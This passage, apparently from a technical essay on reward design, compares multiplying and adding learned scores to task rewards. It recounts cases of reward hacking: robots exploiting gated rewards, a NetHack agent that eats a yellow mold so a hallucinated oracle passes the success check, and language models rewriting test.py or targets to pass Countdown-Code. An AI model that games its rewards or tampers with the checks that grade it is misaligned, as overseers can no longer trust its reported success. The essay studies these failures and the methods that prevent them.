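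Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of added reward can make a worse policy look best in some environment, unless the designer knows more about the environment. They traced several well-known failures to such rewards. In one, retold in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024), a soccer robot earned reward for touching the ball and learned to stand beside it and vibrate.

METRA's reward already has the safe form, with γ = 1 and a potential of φ(s) · z, the robot's position on the map in the assigned direction. Park and colleagues derived it by writing the robot's final position as a sum of single steps. The final position does not cancel, so the robot has something to learn. Multiplying the reward by f breaks the cancellation between steps, because the outward step counts in full while the same step back is multiplied by α.

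### The flaw in the claimed equivalence

In an appendix, Yang and colleagues argue that multiplying METRA's reward by f is equivalent to leaving the reward alone and changing the limit on how far the robot's point may move in one step, from 1 to f(s′). If this were correct, it would rule out laps, because changing the limit leaves a reward that still cancels around a loop.

The derivation defines a rescaled map, φ̃(s) = f(s)φ(s), and treats the multiplied reward as the change in φ̃. The two are not equal:

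f(s′)φ(s′) − f(s)φ(s) = f(s′)(φ(s′) − φ(s)) + (f(s′) − f(s))φ(s).

The left side is the change in φ̃, and the first term on the right is what the robot is trained on, before the multiplication by z. The second term is zero when the score is the same before and after the step, but usually not when the score changes. In the corridor, the score changes whenever the robot turns over or gets up. Suppose the robot tips over on the spot at the far end, where its position is 10. The change in φ̃ is −10, which cancels everything it earned on the way out. But the multiplied reward for that step is zero because the robot's position hasn't changed, so it keeps what it earned and can gain the same amount again on each lap.

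The substitution also requires dividing by f, which is impossible when f is 0. Yang and colleagues set f to 0 for disapproved states in their main experiments.

The two versions can give very different rewards. If α is 0 and the limit on step length is f(s′), a step into an upside-down state can't move the robot's point on the map. The robot can tip over at one end of the corridor, roll to the other and get up, so the two ends must be almost at the same point on the map. Running the corridor upright would then earn almost nothing, whereas it earns 10 under the product.

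Kim and colleagues had published a very similar derivation for DoDont. Their weight depends on a pair of consecutive states, so their rescaled map would have to give the same state different values depending on which state came next. They also trained a robot on each version. With the changed limit, Quadruped got worse at first and took a long time to stand up again, while the multiplied reward worked from early on. They attributed the difference to delay, because the map has to learn the classifier's judgements before they can affect the reward. Delay may well be part of it, but the two versions reward different things, so there was no reason to expect the same behaviour.

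METRA's reward is immune to loops, but we can't infer that the multiplied reward is too. The robots' measured performance is unaffected, since Yang and colleagues trained FoG on the multiplied reward itself.

### Crossing bad ground because it is free

Suppose a track has 10 safe steps, then a hazard 5 steps long, then 30 more safe steps. A robot that stops at the edge of the hazard earns 10. One that walks through earns 10 + 0 + 30 = 40. The scorer again rates every state correctly, but a disapproved step earns 0, the same as standing still, so the robot loses only time by crossing the hazard.

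This also applies when there is a safe way round. If there is plenty of open ground beyond the hazard, going round earns 5 units of progress that the robot would forfeit by going straight through, but each extra step of the detour loses it 1 unit later on. The robot therefore earns more by going straight through if the detour takes more than 5 extra steps. It forfeits the same 5 units whether the hazard is a wet floor or a stairwell.

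Some of METRA's random directions point into the hazard. A robot given one of these directions earns 0 for each step inside the hazard, 0 for standing still, and -1 for each step it retreats over safe ground, so nothing in the reward keeps it out of the hazard. This may partly explain why the cheetah that received two instructions stopped flipping but kept entering the forbidden side of the track.

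### Testing the repairs

Several changes to the reward seem like they might help. The table applies each one to the same three examples, with the honest alternative in the first row.

| Reward rule | Misread tumbling, per step | Ten laps of the corridor | Crossing the hazard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Honest behaviour, for comparison | 1.0 | 10 | 10 |
| Product with α = 0 | 1.5 | 100 | 40 |
| Product, but backward steps cost their full amount | 1.5 | 0 | 40 |
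| Change in f × position | 1.5 | 0 | 45 |
| Product, minus 7 for each disapproved step | 1.5 | −600 | 5 |
| The same, but no step earns less than 0 | 1.5 | 100 | 40 |
| Product, and the episode ends at the first disapproved step | 1.5 | 10 | 10 |

The column for misread tumbling never changes. Every rule relies on the scorer's verdict, and none of them helps where the verdict is wrong.

If backward steps receive their full penalty, the robot can't gain reward by going out and returning, because no step earns more than METRA's own reward for it, and METRA's reward adds up to zero around any loop. This rule doesn't address the hazard, because the robot crosses it by moving forward. It would also make early training harder. A robot that tumbles at random would earn nothing for rolling forward and receive the full penalty for rolling back, so its average reward for moving would be negative. Quadruped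 already stayed near its starting point at α = 0, and I expect this rule to make that worse.

Rewarding the change in f × position, which is the reward the faulty derivation needed, also gives laps no net reward. But the total reward then depends only on the first and last states, so a robot can roll the whole way upside down, get up on the last step and still be rewarded for the full distance.

A more cautious approach is to add the foundation model's score as a potential instead of multiplying by it. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) proposes this for feedback from a language model. The model's errors then can't change which policies are best, although a bad potential can slow learning without limit. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) points out that the classical guarantee also assumes the potential stays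 fixed during training. The cheetah's base reward neither rewards nor penalizes flipping, so a score that can't change which policy is best can't rule out flips. To rule them out, the score has to be able to change which policy is best, and if the scorer is wrong, it can change it for the worse.

A large enough penalty stops the robot from crossing the hazard. With a penalty of c for each disapproved step, crossing earns 40 − 5c, so the robot stays put only if c is greater than 6. If there were 300 safe steps on the far side instead of 30, c would have to exceed 60. To set c, the designer therefore needs to know roughly how much reward lies beyond the hazard.

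Large penalties also make false alarms more harmful. Suppose the scorer wrongly disapproves of one running step in five but never of standing still. Running then earns 0.8 − 0.2c per step, so the robot does better to stand still once c is above 4. At c = 7, the penalty in the table, honest running loses 0.6 per step. Kim and colleagues found that their hand-written penalty for flipping interfered with learning to run, and they blamed a milder version of this problem.

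Penalties have had mixed results in practice. *Artificial Intelligence for Prosthetics* (2019) collects entries to a competition on controlling a simulated skeleton. In one entry, agents were "satisfied with standing still" until the designers multiplied the penalty for not moving by 8. The designers otherwise added only penalties, because agents in their trials had pursued positive bonuses for their own sake. *Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End* (2022) describes a robot that received its main reward at the end of the episode and received penalties along the way, which were larger while it walked. Because later rewards and penalties count for less, the robot gained by delaying walking. With a discount factor of 0.99, for instance, a penalty that arrives 100 steps later counts for only 37% as much.

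Designers of walking robots sometimes soften penalties to avoid this. *Shape Your Body* (2026) multiplies them by a coefficient between 0 and 1 that follows a training schedule, and replaces the sum of most reward terms with 0 whenever it would be negative. A robot that moves badly early in training then has less incentive to stop moving. In the hazard example, however, replacing negative sums with 0 would turn a penalty of 7 per step into 0, just as a gate does, and crossing would earn 40 again.

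Ending the episode at the first disapproved step removes the gain from both laps and crossings, and the designer doesn't have to choose a size for the penalty. But if the scorer wrongly disapproves of one step in five, an honest run lasts four approved steps on average and earns about 4 instead of 200. Ending episodes early can also teach a robot to avoid risky movements when standing still earns something. The legged robot in *Light-Loco-Parkour* (2026) had to match a commanded speed without ending its episode early. With only the basic reward for matching that speed, it never learned to cross difficult terrain. A common remedy is to add a reward for reaching a position further ahead, but this robot couldn't track its own position.

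## The NetHack agent that learned to hallucinate its goal

When a designer adds a score to the base reward instead of multiplying the two, an agent can earn reward from the score alone and learn skills it would never have learned from the base reward. In *Motif*, Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) trained agents this way to play the video game NetHack. One agent used its new skills to exploit a mistake in the base reward that no earlier agent had found.

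In NetHack, a player explores a dungeon, fights monsters and collects objects, and has to start again after dying. The dungeon is different in every game. The NetHack Learning Environment, a version of the game for training agents, comes with several tasks. One rewards points scored in the game. Another, the oracle task, gives a reward of 50 only for getting next to a character called the oracle, several levels down. An untrained agent almost never gets that far by chance, so if this is the only reward, it has almost no rewards to learn from.

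### A reward made from game messages

Between 10% and 20% of NetHack's screens show a short message, such as "You find a hidden door" or "You kill the newt!". Motif turns these messages into a reward in three phases.

In the first phase, Klissarov and colleagues recorded games played by agents that were learning to collect points, and drew 500,000 pairs of screens from these games. They showed the messages from each pair to Llama 2 70B, a language model from Meta, and asked which one suggested more progress, or whether neither did. They prompted it to favour agents that maximise their points, and gave killing monsters, collecting gold and going downstairs as examples.

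In the second phase, they fitted a small reward model to Llama's answers. It gives each message a number, and the numbers for two messages predict how likely Llama is to prefer the first:

P(first preferred) = e^r₁ / (e^r₁ + e^r₂).

If the numbers are 2 and 1, for example, the predicted probability is 73%. Fitting adjusts the numbers until the predictions match Llama's answers as closely as possible. Llama is no longer needed after this.

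In the third phase, the agent plays the game and trains on a weighted sum,

r = w₁m + w₂b,

where m is the message reward, which comes from the reward model, and b is the task reward. The weight on m was 0.1. The weight on b was also 0.1 when the task was to collect points, but 10 for the other tasks. Reaching the oracle therefore added 500 to the sum, while a new message that the reward model rated highly added a few tenths.

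### Limiting what repetition can earn

The reward model's rating goes through two changes before it becomes m. First, a threshold sets the lower half of the ratings to zero, because Llama's preferences are noisy. As with FoG's gate, bad events then carry no penalty. "You kick the kitten" is among the lowest-rated messages, but an agent that kicks its pet loses no message reward.

The second change divides the number by N³, where N is how many times the same message has appeared in the current game. A message that earns 1 the first time earns 1/8 the second time and 1/27 the third. The total stays below 1.21 however often the message repeats, whereas a hundred appearances would earn 100 without the division.

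*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves how much harm a repeatable reward for an intermediate step can do. In its example, an agent waits in a state with reward 0, passes through a second with reward −1, and reaches a third with reward M before starting over. Suppose M is 200 and each attempt to leave the first state succeeds 1% of the time. An agent that always moves on earns about 1.95 per step on average. Now suppose the designer wants to encourage the second state because it leads to the third, and raises its reward from −1 to 2.1, a small change compared with the 200 at the goal. Staying in the second state now earns 2.1 per step and moving on earns only 1.98, so the best policy under the new reward is to stay there forever, even though this earns −1 per step under the true reward.

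Motif's message reward also goes to intermediate steps, such as opening doors. When Klissarov and colleagues removed the division by N³, the agent got stuck in endless loops. Llama's preferences encouraged the agent to seek out armour and weapons, but its allowed actions didn't include any way to use them. In *Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback*, Zheng, Henaff and colleagues (2024) found the division just as important in a different method, which rewards messages that resemble a written goal. Without the division, success fell to zero on all three tasks they tried.

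The division would also make the laps in the corridor unrewarding, if one could count them. Counting is easy in NetHack because its messages repeat word for word. It can still miss some repetition, since finding three gold pieces and finding four produce different messages. A robot's camera images rarely repeat exactly, so it is less obvious what to count.

### More points than an agent trained on points

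Agents trained on the message reward alone collected more points than agents trained on points, and agents trained on the sum of the two rewards collected even more. According to Klissarov and colleagues, the agent trained on points hurried down the dungeon and met monsters it was too weak to fight. The agent trained on messages stayed alive longer, killed more monsters and gained more experience.

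Part of the advantage is probably timing. Llama ranks a message about an opening door highly because something useful may lie behind it, so the agent earns reward before it finds anything. The potentials of Ng and colleagues can also reward an agent for reaching a promising position. But Motif adds the rating itself, not the change in a potential, so their guarantee that the best policy stays the same doesn't apply.

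The message reward wasn't independent of the points. The prompt mentioned them, and the saved games came from agents that had trained for a billion steps to earn points. When Klissarov and colleagues removed the hints from the prompt, the agent still played well but collected fewer points.

Points are also a poor measure of good play. ICLR Blogposts' *Revisiting The NetHack Learning Environment* notes that new monsters keep appearing on every level, so an agent can stay on the easy levels and collect points without getting closer to winning. How the agents treated the player's pet is better evidence that the message reward captured something people care about. Killing the pet earns points, and the agent trained on points killed it in 99% of games, compared with 33% for the agent trained on messages, though the latter figure varied a lot between training runs.

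### How the agent found its oracle

On the oracle task, agents trained on the task reward alone or the message reward alone never succeeded. An agent trained on the sum of the two reached a success rate of about 30%. No earlier method had made meaningful progress on this task without demonstrations from expert players.

When Klissarov and colleagues watched the successful games, they saw that the agent almost never left the first level. It did the following instead:

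1. It stayed alive for thousands of turns until it met a yellow mold, a monster whose corpse causes hallucinations.
2. It killed the mold and ate the corpse.
3. While it was hallucinating, the game displayed other monsters as randomly chosen creatures.
4. It stood next to a monster without attacking and waited for the monster's appearance to change.
5. When the monster happened to look like the oracle, the software declared the task complete.

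This worked because the software checks for success by looking for the oracle's symbol next to the agent's on the displayed map (D'Oro, 2023, *Wireheading and misalignment by composition on NetHack*). Hallucination changes the symbols on that map. D'Oro calls the behaviour "wireheading", meaning that the agent interferes with the sensor its reward depends on.

A reader of D'Oro's post doubted that the agent could succeed so often. With about 385 kinds of monster, the agent would need around 137 turns beside a creature that was probably attacking it to have a 30% chance of seeing the oracle. One of the two lead researchers looked again and found that pressing Enter changes the hallucinated appearance without using a turn, so the agent could press it repeatedly beside a monster without being hit. If all 385 appearances are equally likely, about 890 presses give a 90% chance of success.

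### Misalignment by composition

Klissarov and colleagues call this "misalignment by composition", where an agent behaves acceptably when trained on either of two rewards alone but badly when trained on both. The message reward trained the agent to survive, fight and explore, and the task reward gave it an incentive to use these skills to exploit the faulty check.

The list of highly rated messages supports this account. It includes several about killing monsters and two that offer the agent a corpse to eat, so the message reward probably encouraged the first half of the exploit directly. In the second half, the agent gives up some message reward by leaving alone a monster it would normally kill, but the reward of 500 for finding the oracle easily outweighs that loss.

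The task reward on its own was "aligned" only in the weak sense that the agent trained on it learned nothing and so never tested the check. A hallucinated oracle would have earned the full 50 under the task reward alone, and a good enough explorer might have found the exploit without Llama's help. The sum of the two rewards may not even be higher for the exploit than for an honest search, since both earn the same 500 and an honest trip down the dungeon probably produces more new messages. The message reward changed which behaviours training could reach.

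Two rewards can also combine badly when an agent has fully optimised each of them. Suppose a chatbot earns one reward for warmth and another for detail. A warm, brief answer earns 10 for warmth and 0 for detail, a dry, thorough answer earns 0 and 10, and a flattering answer full of invented facts earns 7 and 7. Training on either reward alone leads to an honest answer, but the invented answer scores higher when the rewards are added (14 to 10) or multiplied (49 to 0). Designers therefore have to test the combined reward, even if each part has passed its own test. D'Oro gives a similar warning about chatbots, which often train on several rewards at once.

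Multiplying the two rewards might well have prevented the NetHack exploit, but the agent would probably not have found the oracle either. The oracle task gives no reward until the agent succeeds, so the product would also have been zero until then. The agent would have had as little to learn from as one trained on the task reward alone.

### A different prompt and a stricter check

Klissarov and colleagues then reworded the prompt. They asked for much the same judgement, but called the texts "messages" instead of "descriptions" and told Llama to comment on its uncertainty. An agent trained with the resulting reward went down the dungeon and looked for the real oracle.

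Nobody could have predicted this exploit by reading the two prompts, and the usual measurements would not have revealed it either. The two prompts led to about the same performance when the task was to collect points, and on the oracle task the software counts a hallucinated oracle as a success. The researchers discovered the exploit only because they watched the games.

In an appendix, they also tested a stricter version of the task called "oracle-sober", in which success doesn't count while the agent is hallucinating. The agent trained on the sum still succeeded, though less often than before. This is good evidence that the success check was at fault, since correcting it was enough to get real successes with the same kind of message reward. The correction was easy once they knew about the hallucinations.

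A better scorer might not have helped. On the original oracle task, agents succeeded much more consistently with preferences from Llama 2 70B than with preferences from the 13B and 7B versions. If most of these successes were hallucinated, the more knowledgeable model made the exploit more common.

### Later work

*AI Finds A Way* retells the case as an example of foundation models making an old problem worse. It argues that a language model's judgments of progress can help an agent discover unknown exploits, so researchers should never assume that an environment has no exploits just because earlier agents found none. It gives the success rate as 40%, not the original 30%, but doesn't report a new experiment.

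The closest thing to a replication is a study by Zheng and colleagues, two of whom also worked on Motif. They reran Motif with the original code and a newer model, Llama 3.1, and found no significant difference between its 8B and 70B versions on the oracle task. They also built ONI, which doesn't need saved games because a language model rates messages while the agent trains. ONI's agents also succeeded on the oracle task, while an agent trained on the task reward alone failed completely.

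Zheng and colleagues mention that agents can hack this task, and say they included it for completeness. They don't report how their own agents succeeded, so some or all of those successes may have been hallucinations. This would be fairly easy to check, because the code that Klissarov and colleagues released includes the stricter task and Llama's answers to both prompts. For now, the evidence for misalignment by composition in NetHack is a single exploit, which appeared with one of the two prompts the researchers compared.

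## Multiplying against adding rewards when the tests can be cheated

Language models that train on arithmetic or programming problems usually solve some of them from the start, whereas the NetHack agent at first never reached the oracle. Researchers can therefore use these models to compare adding and multiplying rewards directly. Damani and colleagues did this on a task where the model can cheat by rewriting the test that grades it.

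### A test that the model can rewrite

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) bases its task on a number game. The model receives a few numbers and a target, and must reach the target by arithmetic, using each number exactly once. With 2, 29 and 54 and a target of 56, for example, (54 / 2) + 29 works. The model is given two files. The first, solution.py, contains the numbers, the target and a blank for the answer, and the second, test.py, contains a function that checks the answer. The model returns both files but is supposed to leave test.py unchanged. It can cheat by rewriting the function to accept any answer, or by changing the target in solution.py to one it can reach.

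The proxy reward uses the returned test and the gold reward uses the original one, so a wrong answer returned with a test that accepts any answer gets a proxy reward of 1 and a gold reward of 0.

Whether models learned to cheat depended heavily on what they had imitated first. Khalifa and colleagues collected 15,599 worked examples from o4-mini, an OpenAI model, which had cheated in about 1.2% of them. Only two of eight models learned to cheat when trained on the proxy reward without these examples. When the others imitated the examples first, all but one of those with 7 or 8 billion parameters also learned to cheat. One that did, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, ended up cheating on more than 96% of problems.

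### A discriminator that trains alongside the model

Damani and colleagues call their method VARL (Verifiable and Adversarial Reinforcement Learning). Its reward is

r = t × D,

where t is 1 if the solution passes the test and 0 otherwise. D comes from a second network, the discriminator, which estimates the probability that an output came from the demonstrations and not from the model. On this task the demonstrations were again o4-mini's, and the discriminator saw the two returned files but not the model's reasoning.

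The discriminator starts as a copy of the same language model and keeps training throughout. It learns to give demonstrations a high probability and the model's outputs a low one. Of the model's outputs, it trains only on those that pass the test, since the rest earn 0 whatever score it gives them. The model learns by GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which samples several answers to each problem and reinforces those that earn more than the group's average.

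A product like this can reward failing more than passing if the score can be negative. Suppose the score were the logarithm of D/(1 − D), a common choice in this kind of training. An answer that passes the test with D = 0.2 would then earn about −1.4, while an answer that fails would earn 0. Damani and colleagues use the probability itself partly to avoid this.

### From 20% to 60% correct

They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a model with 3 billion parameters, on 15,000 problems. It first imitated the demonstrations, 10% of which cheated. VARL then raised its true accuracy from 20% to 60%, almost as high as that of a model trained directly on the gold reward. The VARL-trained model cheated on 1% of problems.

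When Damani and colleagues trained on the proxy reward alone, the model cheated on more than 96% of problems, both without a KL penalty and with each of two penalty strengths. A cheating answer repeats most of the two files word for word, so its KL divergence from the starting policy can stay low. When they trained on the discriminator's score alone, the model rarely cheated but hardly improved at arithmetic, so it needed both the test to learn correctness and the discriminator to discourage cheating.

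The 1% figure may miss cheating in which the model changes the target. The gold reward runs the model's own solution.py against the original test.py, so if the grader takes the target from solution.py, a model that changes the target still passes. Khalifa and colleagues compared answers with the original problem and found that Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, when it had not imitated any examples, cheated only by changing the target or the numbers. Imitation probably steered Damani and colleagues' model towards the test file instead, as it did the larger model that Khalifa and colleagues examined. The discriminator also received both files and could learn to recognise a changed target, but it would still be worth checking for changed targets directly.

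### The rise near step 30

Under VARL, the rate of cheating rose around step 30 of training and soon fell back to nearly zero. Damani and colleagues suggest that once cheating became common, the discriminator learned to treat it as a sign of the model's own work.

Their formula for an ideal discriminator supports this. If a kind of output makes up a share d of the demonstrations and a share m of the model's passing outputs, the ideal discriminator gives it

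D = d / (d + m).

With 10% of demonstrations cheating, the rewards for passing outputs are as follows:

| Share of the model's passing outputs that cheat | Reward for cheating | Reward for an honest solution |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 0.91 | 0.48 |
| 10% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 50% | 0.17 | 0.64 |

While the model rarely cheats, an ideal discriminator rewards cheating more than an honest solution, because cheating is then more typical of the demonstrations than of the model. The reward for cheating falls below that for an honest solution only once the model cheats more often than the demonstrations do.

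By this calculation, cheating should settle at 10% or more of passing outputs, but the measured rate is much lower. Perhaps the model's way of cheating looked different from o4-mini's, so the discriminator could tell them apart. The discriminator's training data may also have helped, since half of the model outputs in it come from a store of everything that has passed the test so far, including the cheating from around step 30. A designer shouldn't count on a rate this low when more of the demonstrations contain cheating.

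### Why the product worked and the sum did not

Damani and colleagues also trained a model on the sum t + D, which did substantially worse than the product on Countdown-Code. The table shows why, assuming the discriminator gives 0 to cheating it recognises and 0.5 to anything it can't tell from a demonstration.

| Output | t | D | Added | Multiplied |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct answer, original test | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
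| Wrong answer, original test | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Rewritten test, recognised | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Rewritten test, not recognised | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

A correct answer earns the highest reward under either rule, but a model that solves only 20% of problems can't reliably produce one. When the rewards are added, its honest attempts earn 0.7 on average, while rewriting the test earns 1 every time, even though the discriminator recognises the cheating. Honest attempts earn more on average only once the model solves more than half of the problems, and a model that has switched to cheating gets little practice at arithmetic. When the rewards are multiplied, honest attempts earn 0.1 on average, which is more than the 0 earned by recognised cheating.

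The last row is the same for cheating as for a correct answer. Multiplying does not protect against cheating that the discriminator misses, and even a partial miss can leave cheating with the higher reward. If the discriminator gave cheating a probability of 0.15, cheating would still earn more than honest attempts that succeed 20% of the time.

Damani and colleagues tested a sum that gave both parts the same weight. If D counted double, honest attempts in the example would earn 1.2 on average and recognised cheating would still earn 1. A sum with different weights might therefore have worked.

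In a second experiment, on fixing bugs in Python programs, it made little difference whether the rewards were multiplied or added. The demonstrations were repairs by human programmers, who usually change only a few lines. A model trained on test results alone produced correct programs but rewrote them from scratch. VARL raised accuracy from 50% to 65% while keeping the edits small, and adding the rewards worked about as well. The model submits only the repaired program, so it can't rewrite the tests, and a small edit can satisfy both parts of the reward. Adding seems to do the most damage when the easiest way to earn one part of the reward ruins the other part.

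### What the success depended on

VARL's discriminator keeps training alongside the model. CLIP, which multiplied the cheetah's reward, never changed during training, so a flip that wrongly earned a high score once would earn it every time. If a trick wrongly earns a high score from VARL's discriminator, the model uses it more often, and the discriminator then receives more examples of it labelled as the model's work. Updating the discriminator also makes training less stable. Damani and colleagues trained the discriminator alone for 20 steps before the model started learning, and they paused its training whenever it became too accurate, so that it didn't get too far ahead of the model. They write that these measures reduced the instability but didn't eliminate it.

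The discriminator also has to rely on the right features. In a third experiment, on writing stories, a discriminator that read the full text relied heavily on length. The model's stories then swung between long and short as it optimised for the discriminator's score, and it earned less reward from the judge that rated their quality. Damani and colleagues fixed this by having another language model summarise each story's plot, characters and style, and showing the discriminator only the summary. DoDont's classifier had similarly relied on the wrong feature, the colour of the floor. On Countdown-Code, the right feature, a rewritten test file, was also easy to detect.

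Khalifa and colleagues point out that all cheating on this task involves tampering with a file, so a simple program can detect it by comparing the returned file with the original. They tried subtracting a penalty of 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75 from the reward whenever the model cheated. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, this brought cheating below 20%, and true accuracy kept improving. Even the largest penalty leaves a reward of 0.25 for cheating on a problem the model can't solve, which may be why some cheating remained. When they instead removed the cheating examples before the model imitated them, the model hardly ever cheated afterwards and solved about 78% of problems.

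VARL's test was therefore severe partly because of its own demonstrations. A designer who can check the demonstrations once, before training, may not need a discriminator to prevent this kind of cheating. A discriminator would be more useful against tricks that nobody has thought to check for, if honest demonstrations exist and the tricks make the output look different from them. Countdown-Code doesn't test this, because its tricks are few and well known.

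### Rewards that pay a bonus for correct answers

In most language-model training, designers trust the correctness check, while the additional reward is easier to game. Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, studied models that earned one reward for correct answers and another for something easier, such as brevity. When trained on correctness alone, one model took 205 tokens (words or pieces of words) to work out correctly that dividing 46 to the power of 925 by 21 leaves a remainder of 4. When trained on the sum of correctness and brevity, it wrongly answered "1" in 8 tokens.

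Li and colleagues prove that, in a simplified version of GRPO, training on a sum of equally weighted rewards favours the easier one. Suppose a guess is always brief and never right, while careful work is right 90% of the time and never brief. The guess earns 1 and the careful work earns 0.9 on average, so training moves towards guessing, even if the model starts out working carefully. Halving the reward for brevity fixes this example but fails on problems the model solves less than half the time. This fits their experiments, in which a lower weight delayed the collapse without preventing it, and a weight that was safe for a model of one size failed for another.

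The proof covers every rule that treats the two rewards alike and gives a higher total for one success than for none. It doesn't cover a plain product, which gives zero for a single success. The product's drawback here is that a correct but long answer would get nothing. Li and colleagues instead reward every correct answer and give only correct answers a bonus for brevity. With this rule, Qwen3-4B solved 58.1% of problems in at least one of four attempts, compared with 22.0% with the sum. Its answers were also 44% shorter than those of a model trained on correctness alone.

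*ReCode* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used the same kind of gate for programming. A program that passes its tests earns 1 plus a learned score for the quality of the reasoning behind it, and a program that fails earns neither. (Both can earn a small extra reward for correct formatting.) When every sampled program passes, test results alone would rank them equally, so the reasoning score also gives GRPO differences to learn from. A 7-billion-parameter model averaged 58.5% across several programming benchmarks, compared with 54.9% when trained without the reasoning score. This comparison supports using the score but doesn't isolate the effect of the gate.

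A gated bonus would not have helped on Countdown-Code. If the reward were t + t × D, cheating that the scorer recognised would still earn 1 + 0 = 1, as it does under addition, while honest attempts with a 20% success rate would earn only 0.3 on average. The bonus rule removes the reward for a wrong answer that the scorer rates highly, but it still gives the full test reward for any pass, including one obtained by cheating. When the model can cheat on the test itself, the scorer has to be able to cancel the whole reward, as it can in VARL.

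### A gate around a search agent

Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes adding a gate after a summed reward had failed. A language model with 4 billion parameters answered questions using a search tool. It earned reward for a correct answer and for using words from the passages it had found, and lost reward for excessive or repeated searches and badly formed commands. Between steps 500 and 1,000 of training, its reward rose to about 0.50 while the share of exactly correct answers fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. The agent had learned to appear to research carefully without getting the answers right. Training collapsed around step 1,302. Suspecting that answers were being cut off, Verma doubled the maximum answer length, but training collapsed again.

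The new reward was

r = F + g(F) × (everything else),

where F measures how closely the words of the answer match the correct one, from 0 to 1, and g(F) is F × 1/(1 + e^−F). This gate opens gradually. It is 0 when F is 0, about 0.31 when F is 0.5 and 0.73 when F is 1. Verma argues that a smooth gate keeps the reward differentiable and training stable. The first advantage is doubtful, since this kind of training never differentiates the reward. The partial credit probably matters more, because an answer that is nearly right can still earn something for good research.

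The gate multiplies the penalties as well as the bonus, so an agent that gives a completely wrong answer loses no reward, however many pointless searches it made. Similarly, FoG's gate lets a robot enter a hazardous area without losing reward.

When Verma later removed the gate, training did not fail, but the run performed worse, so the gate seems to have helped without being essential. The evidence is fairly rough. Several planned experiments ran out of memory or never finished, and two evaluations of the same final agent, each with 500 questions per dataset, gave average scores of 30.8% and 23.1%. Verma reports the discrepancy and does not claim either figure as the result.

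### When no answer is correct

Verma also warns that if F is close to 0 in almost every attempt, the agent earns almost nothing whatever it does and has nothing to learn from. Verma recommends training on demonstrations first, giving partial credit or starting with easier questions.

Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026), in *VeriGate*, handle this case with a gate that works the opposite way. They trained models on mathematics problems, sampling eight answers to each. If some answers are right and others wrong, VeriGate uses correctness alone. If all eight are wrong, it switches to a process reward model, a network that scores each step of a solution. All the sampled answers were wrong on 45.6% of the problems in the MATH dataset before training, and on 39.9% after one pass through the data.

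The process reward model is easy to game when it supplies the whole reward. On a set of hard problems, its score rose quickly while the share of correct answers stayed flat. This alone is weak evidence of gaming, because Agrawal and colleagues chose problems that the model being trained could hardly ever solve, and correctness stayed near zero under every method. Scores from a second process reward model are better evidence. Answers from the model trained on process scores alone averaged 0.51 on the scorer used in training but only 0.03 on the second scorer, while VeriGate's answers averaged 0.20 and 0.14. Wrong answers with high scores also tended to be longer and have more steps.

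The table shows the percentage of problems that a model with 1.5 billion parameters solved on two benchmarks after training.

| Training reward | MATH-500 | GSM8K |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correctness only | 39.8 | 71.1 |
| Process score only | 14.2 | 31.2 |
| Process score, used only when every answer is wrong | 39.6 | 71.0 |
| VeriGate | 41.6 | 72.1 |
| VeriGate without its gate | 34.0 | 67.7 |

VeriGate does slightly better than the simpler gate in the third row because it gives each step credit for the quality of the steps that follow, instead of combining all the scores into one. On these benchmarks, the gate helps mostly by preventing damage, since training on correctness alone does nearly as well. There was little damage to prevent with a larger model of 7 billion parameters, which scored 61.0% on MATH-500 when trained on process scores alone and 61.7% when trained on correctness alone.

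Agrawal and colleagues also tried adding correctness to the process score at every step, with several weights. Increasing the weight on correctness did not consistently improve the results and sometimes made them worse.

VeriGate relies on the learned scorer when there is no correct answer to check it against, which could let the model game it. Even so, when Agrawal and colleagues trained the smaller model only on the hard problems from MATH, it scored 36.4% on MATH-500 with process scores alone, 35.0% with VeriGate and 20.0% with correctness alone. On problems it almost never solves, the model learned more from a scorer it can game than from a test it nearly always fails.

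## Vision-language models as the only reward

In most of the experiments so far, the reward combined a model's score with another measure, such as distance covered or a test result. Many robot tasks have no such measure. For example, nobody has a program that can tell from a camera image whether a robot is kneeling. Researchers have tried using a vision-language model, which relates pictures to text, as the whole reward for these tasks. A robot can then earn reward just by holding a pose that the model overrates. When the model's score was multiplied by a measure of progress, such a pose earned nothing unless the robot also made progress.

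### Early results with CLIP

In *Vision-Language Models Are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023) trained a simulated humanoid to take up eight poses. The reward was CLIP's score for how well the camera image matched a sentence such as "a humanoid robot kneeling". They could also supply a neutral sentence, "a humanoid robot", and discount anything in the image that didn't help distinguish the two sentences. One of the researchers watched 100 episodes per task and counted an episode as a success if the robot held the pose at least half the time. The robot succeeded every time at kneeling, standing up, raising its arms, doing the splits and sitting in the lotus position. It succeeded at putting its hands on its hips in 64% of episodes, and at standing on one leg and crossing its arms in none.

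Larger versions of CLIP gave better rewards, and only the largest public one was good enough for the kneeling, splits, lotus and raised-arms tasks. Realistic images also helped. In a separate task, where a car has to climb a hill, agents failed with the original plain graphics but succeeded after the researchers added textures to the scene. Rocamonde and colleagues attributed the failures they saw to known limits of the models, such as poor spatial reasoning, and expected larger models to overcome most of them.

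These tasks suited the method because all eight are poses, so a robot succeeds by freezing in the right position. FoG's score-only agent, by contrast, failed by freezing. The two complete failures have two possible explanations, because the researchers tested the version of each policy with the highest CLIP reward. Either training never found the right pose, or some other pose earned at least as high a reward. Scoring a picture of the robot standing correctly on one leg would help settle this. If that picture scored lower than the pose the robot had learned, the learned pose was a false positive.

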